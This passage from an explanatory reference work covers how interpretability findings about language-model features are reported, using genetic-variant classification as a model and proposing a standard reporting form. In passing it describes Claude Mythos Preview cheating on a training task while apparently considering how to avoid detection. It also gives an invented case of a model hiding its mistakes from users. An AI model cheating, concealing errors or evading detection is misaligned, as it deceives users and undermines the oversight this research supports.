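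Brody and colleagues recommend that every report answer five questions: what the researchers found, how much, where it came from, whether it is safe, and what the person should do. Flemming answered the first and last, but said little about the amount or the danger. People who announce a worrying feature often say only what they found.

### Variants of uncertain significance

Medical genetics has a standard way to report a finding that nobody can interpret. A genetic test looks for variants, places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Laboratories usually sort these into five classes: benign, likely benign, of uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing).

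*A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* reports that over half of all the variants that laboratories have interpreted are in the uncertain class. The advice is that patients should typically not change their medical care because of such a variant. For example, if a woman has an uncertain variant in a gene linked to breast cancer, her doctor would not normally recommend preventive surgery because of it, although a strong family history might still justify extra screening.

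Laboratories reclassify variants as they learn more, for example when enough people with a variant turn out to be healthy. *From the patient to the population* reports that most reclassifications are from uncertain to likely benign or benign, and that laboratories very rarely reclassify variants they first considered pathogenic or likely pathogenic. *Recontacting in clinical practice* describes one such case, in which a BRCA1 variant lost its pathogenic classification and a British professional body then issued an alert to find the people who had tested positive for it.

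A new classification is useful only if the patient hears about it. *Variants of uncertain significance in BRCA* found no consensus on whether the laboratory, the doctor or the genetic counsellor has a duty to contact patients again, or whether patients should check for themselves. Patients and doctors also move, which makes contact harder. Years later, guidelines still differed between laboratories and health systems, although patients expected someone to contact them. *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders* recommends checking uncertain variants at least every five years, but the study was small and could not identify the best interval.

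Uncertain results are also more common in people of non-European descent, because genetic databases include too few of them. Their reports are therefore less useful.

Researchers could adopt much of this system for features. The label "of uncertain significance" would mean that someone has assessed a feature without reaching a conclusion, which differs from both "harmless" and "unassessed". Under the advice not to act, nobody should approve or block a release because of such a feature alone. Steps that take little effort, such as reading the transcripts in which the feature is active, would still make sense, just as a laboratory may study a patient's relatives to learn more about a variant.

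Geneticists know that most uncertain variants that are later reclassified turn out to be harmless or probably harmless. Nobody has a similar record for features, so a reassuring base rate would be a guess. A feature's classification may also stop being accurate when developers train the model further. But telling people about changes should be easier than in genetics, because a developer could give each published feature a permanent number, record every change to its classification, and notify subscribers.

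### How findings about features reach readers

Research papers usually contain the necessary qualifications. Templeton and colleagues presented their features for deception and biological weapons along with the "mere existence" argument. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also qualified its claims about the features active during the search for credentials. A reader who reads the whole passage learns how limited the claim is.

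People repeat the label, and those qualifications can easily get lost. Public feature browsers, the best known being Neuronpedia, let anyone look up a feature and see an automatically written label with passages that strongly activate it. The passages help readers judge the label's meaning, but a list of search results for "deception" looks much the same whether researchers have tested the features thoroughly or not at all. A browser could show the confidence level from the label scale next to each label, with "not assessed for safety" as the default.

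Developers' own summaries for the public can also go further than the research behind them. In May 2026 Anthropic published a post about natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tool that describes a model's activations in prose. Three of its phrases are stronger than the measurements support:

| Wording in the post | What Anthropic measured | A closer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" | One copy of the model wrote descriptions from which another could reconstruct most of the variation in the activations. Some descriptions contained false details. | Turning Claude's activations into descriptions that are sometimes wrong |
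| NLAs "succeeded in this test" | AI agents with the tool found a model's hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without it. | NLAs raised the success rate from under 3% to 12–15% |
| NLAs "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" | Descriptions showed signs of such awareness on 26% of problems in a programming test, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. | Descriptions suggested awareness of a test far more often during the test than in ordinary use |

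The first phrase is the title, so more people will read it than anything else in the post. It implies that the descriptions are a transcript of the model's thoughts, which nobody can check. The second is defensible, since the tool did much better than the alternatives, but a reader could easily miss that the agents failed at least 85% of the time. The third gives a percentage that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat only as a way to compare tests in the technical paper.

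The post is much better than Flemming's announcement in one respect, because it includes the figures and a frank section on limitations. Anthropic says there that it tries to corroborate the descriptions by independent methods before fully trusting them. Near the top, however, Anthropic contrasts the tool with older ones that need trained researchers to interpret their output, and writes that the new method "does speak for itself". A reader who stopped there would get the wrong idea.

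Verbs can cause the same problem as titles. Anthropic writes that NLAs "revealed" that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. "The descriptions mentioned avoiding detection" would be closer to what the tool produced. The stronger claim may well be true, and the cheating makes it more plausible, but "revealed" obscures the inference from the descriptions to the model's reasoning.

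### A reporting form

A short standard form could keep the important qualifications attached to a finding. The form proposed below is original to this reference work. It records how large the search was, how researchers chose the feature, how far they trust its label, whether the feature affects behaviour, how often it is active in use, and what nobody has examined. The last entry borrows the idea of a review date from genetics.

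The middle column explains what each entry should contain. The right-hand column gives a sample entry for an invented case in which a team studying Model X has told reporters, "We found a deception feature."

| Entry | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The model version, the layer and the number of live features searched | Model X, version 2; one middle layer; 1,000,000 features |
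| Selection | The test that picked out this feature, how many others passed, and how many would pass by chance | 340 features were more active on stories about deceit than on matched stories without it. About 60 passed after the team shuffled the two sets. The team tested only the feature with the largest difference. |
| Label | The wording and its confidence level | "Characters who deceive others", Level 2 (probable) |
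| Causal evidence | The effects of steering at natural strengths and of switching the feature off | Steering raised the share of stories with a liar from 10% to 45%. False answers to factual questions stayed at 2%. In three transcripts where the model had hidden a mistake while the feature was active, switching it off made no difference. |
| Activity in use | The sample, how often the feature was active, and what was happening | Active in 200 of 50,000 conversations (0.4%). Reviewers read all 200 and found only fiction and discussions of lying. |
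| Not examined | Other features, layers, combinations and situations | The other 999,999 features, all other layers, all combinations, and tasks in which the model acts as an agent |
| Review | When the assessment expires | After any further training, or when the model gets new tools |

With these entries, the team could replace its statement with this one:

> We searched a million features in one layer of Model X for links to deception, and tested only one of them. It responds to characters who deceive others, and strengthening it makes the model write more stories about liars. We found no effect on how often the model gives false answers. The feature was active in 0.4% of the conversations we sampled, and we did not see the model deceive the user in any of them. We have not tested any other layer or the model's behaviour as an agent.

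The new statement is four sentences longer than the original, but it no longer suggests that the model deceives people. It also doesn't show that the model is honest. Even with perfect reviewers, finding no deception in 200 conversations is consistent with deception in up to 1.5% of the conversations in which the feature is active, and the model might also deceive people in ways that don't involve the feature.

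The same form can also support a warning. Suppose the model hid its mistakes in 12% of programming tasks, and switching the feature off reduced this to 3%. The statement should begin with the 12% figure, because the behaviour matters more than the feature, and then add that the feature seems to contribute to most of these cases. This finding would justify an announcement even if the feature's label were still uncertain.

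Few reporters would print the whole form, so the team should also write the headline it would like to see. For the invented case, this could be "Model X has a feature for stories about liars", and for the warning, "Model X hid its mistakes in 12% of programming tasks". Filling in the whole form for every feature in a dictionary would take too long, but most entries in a public browser would need only the label, its confidence level and the words "not assessed for safety".
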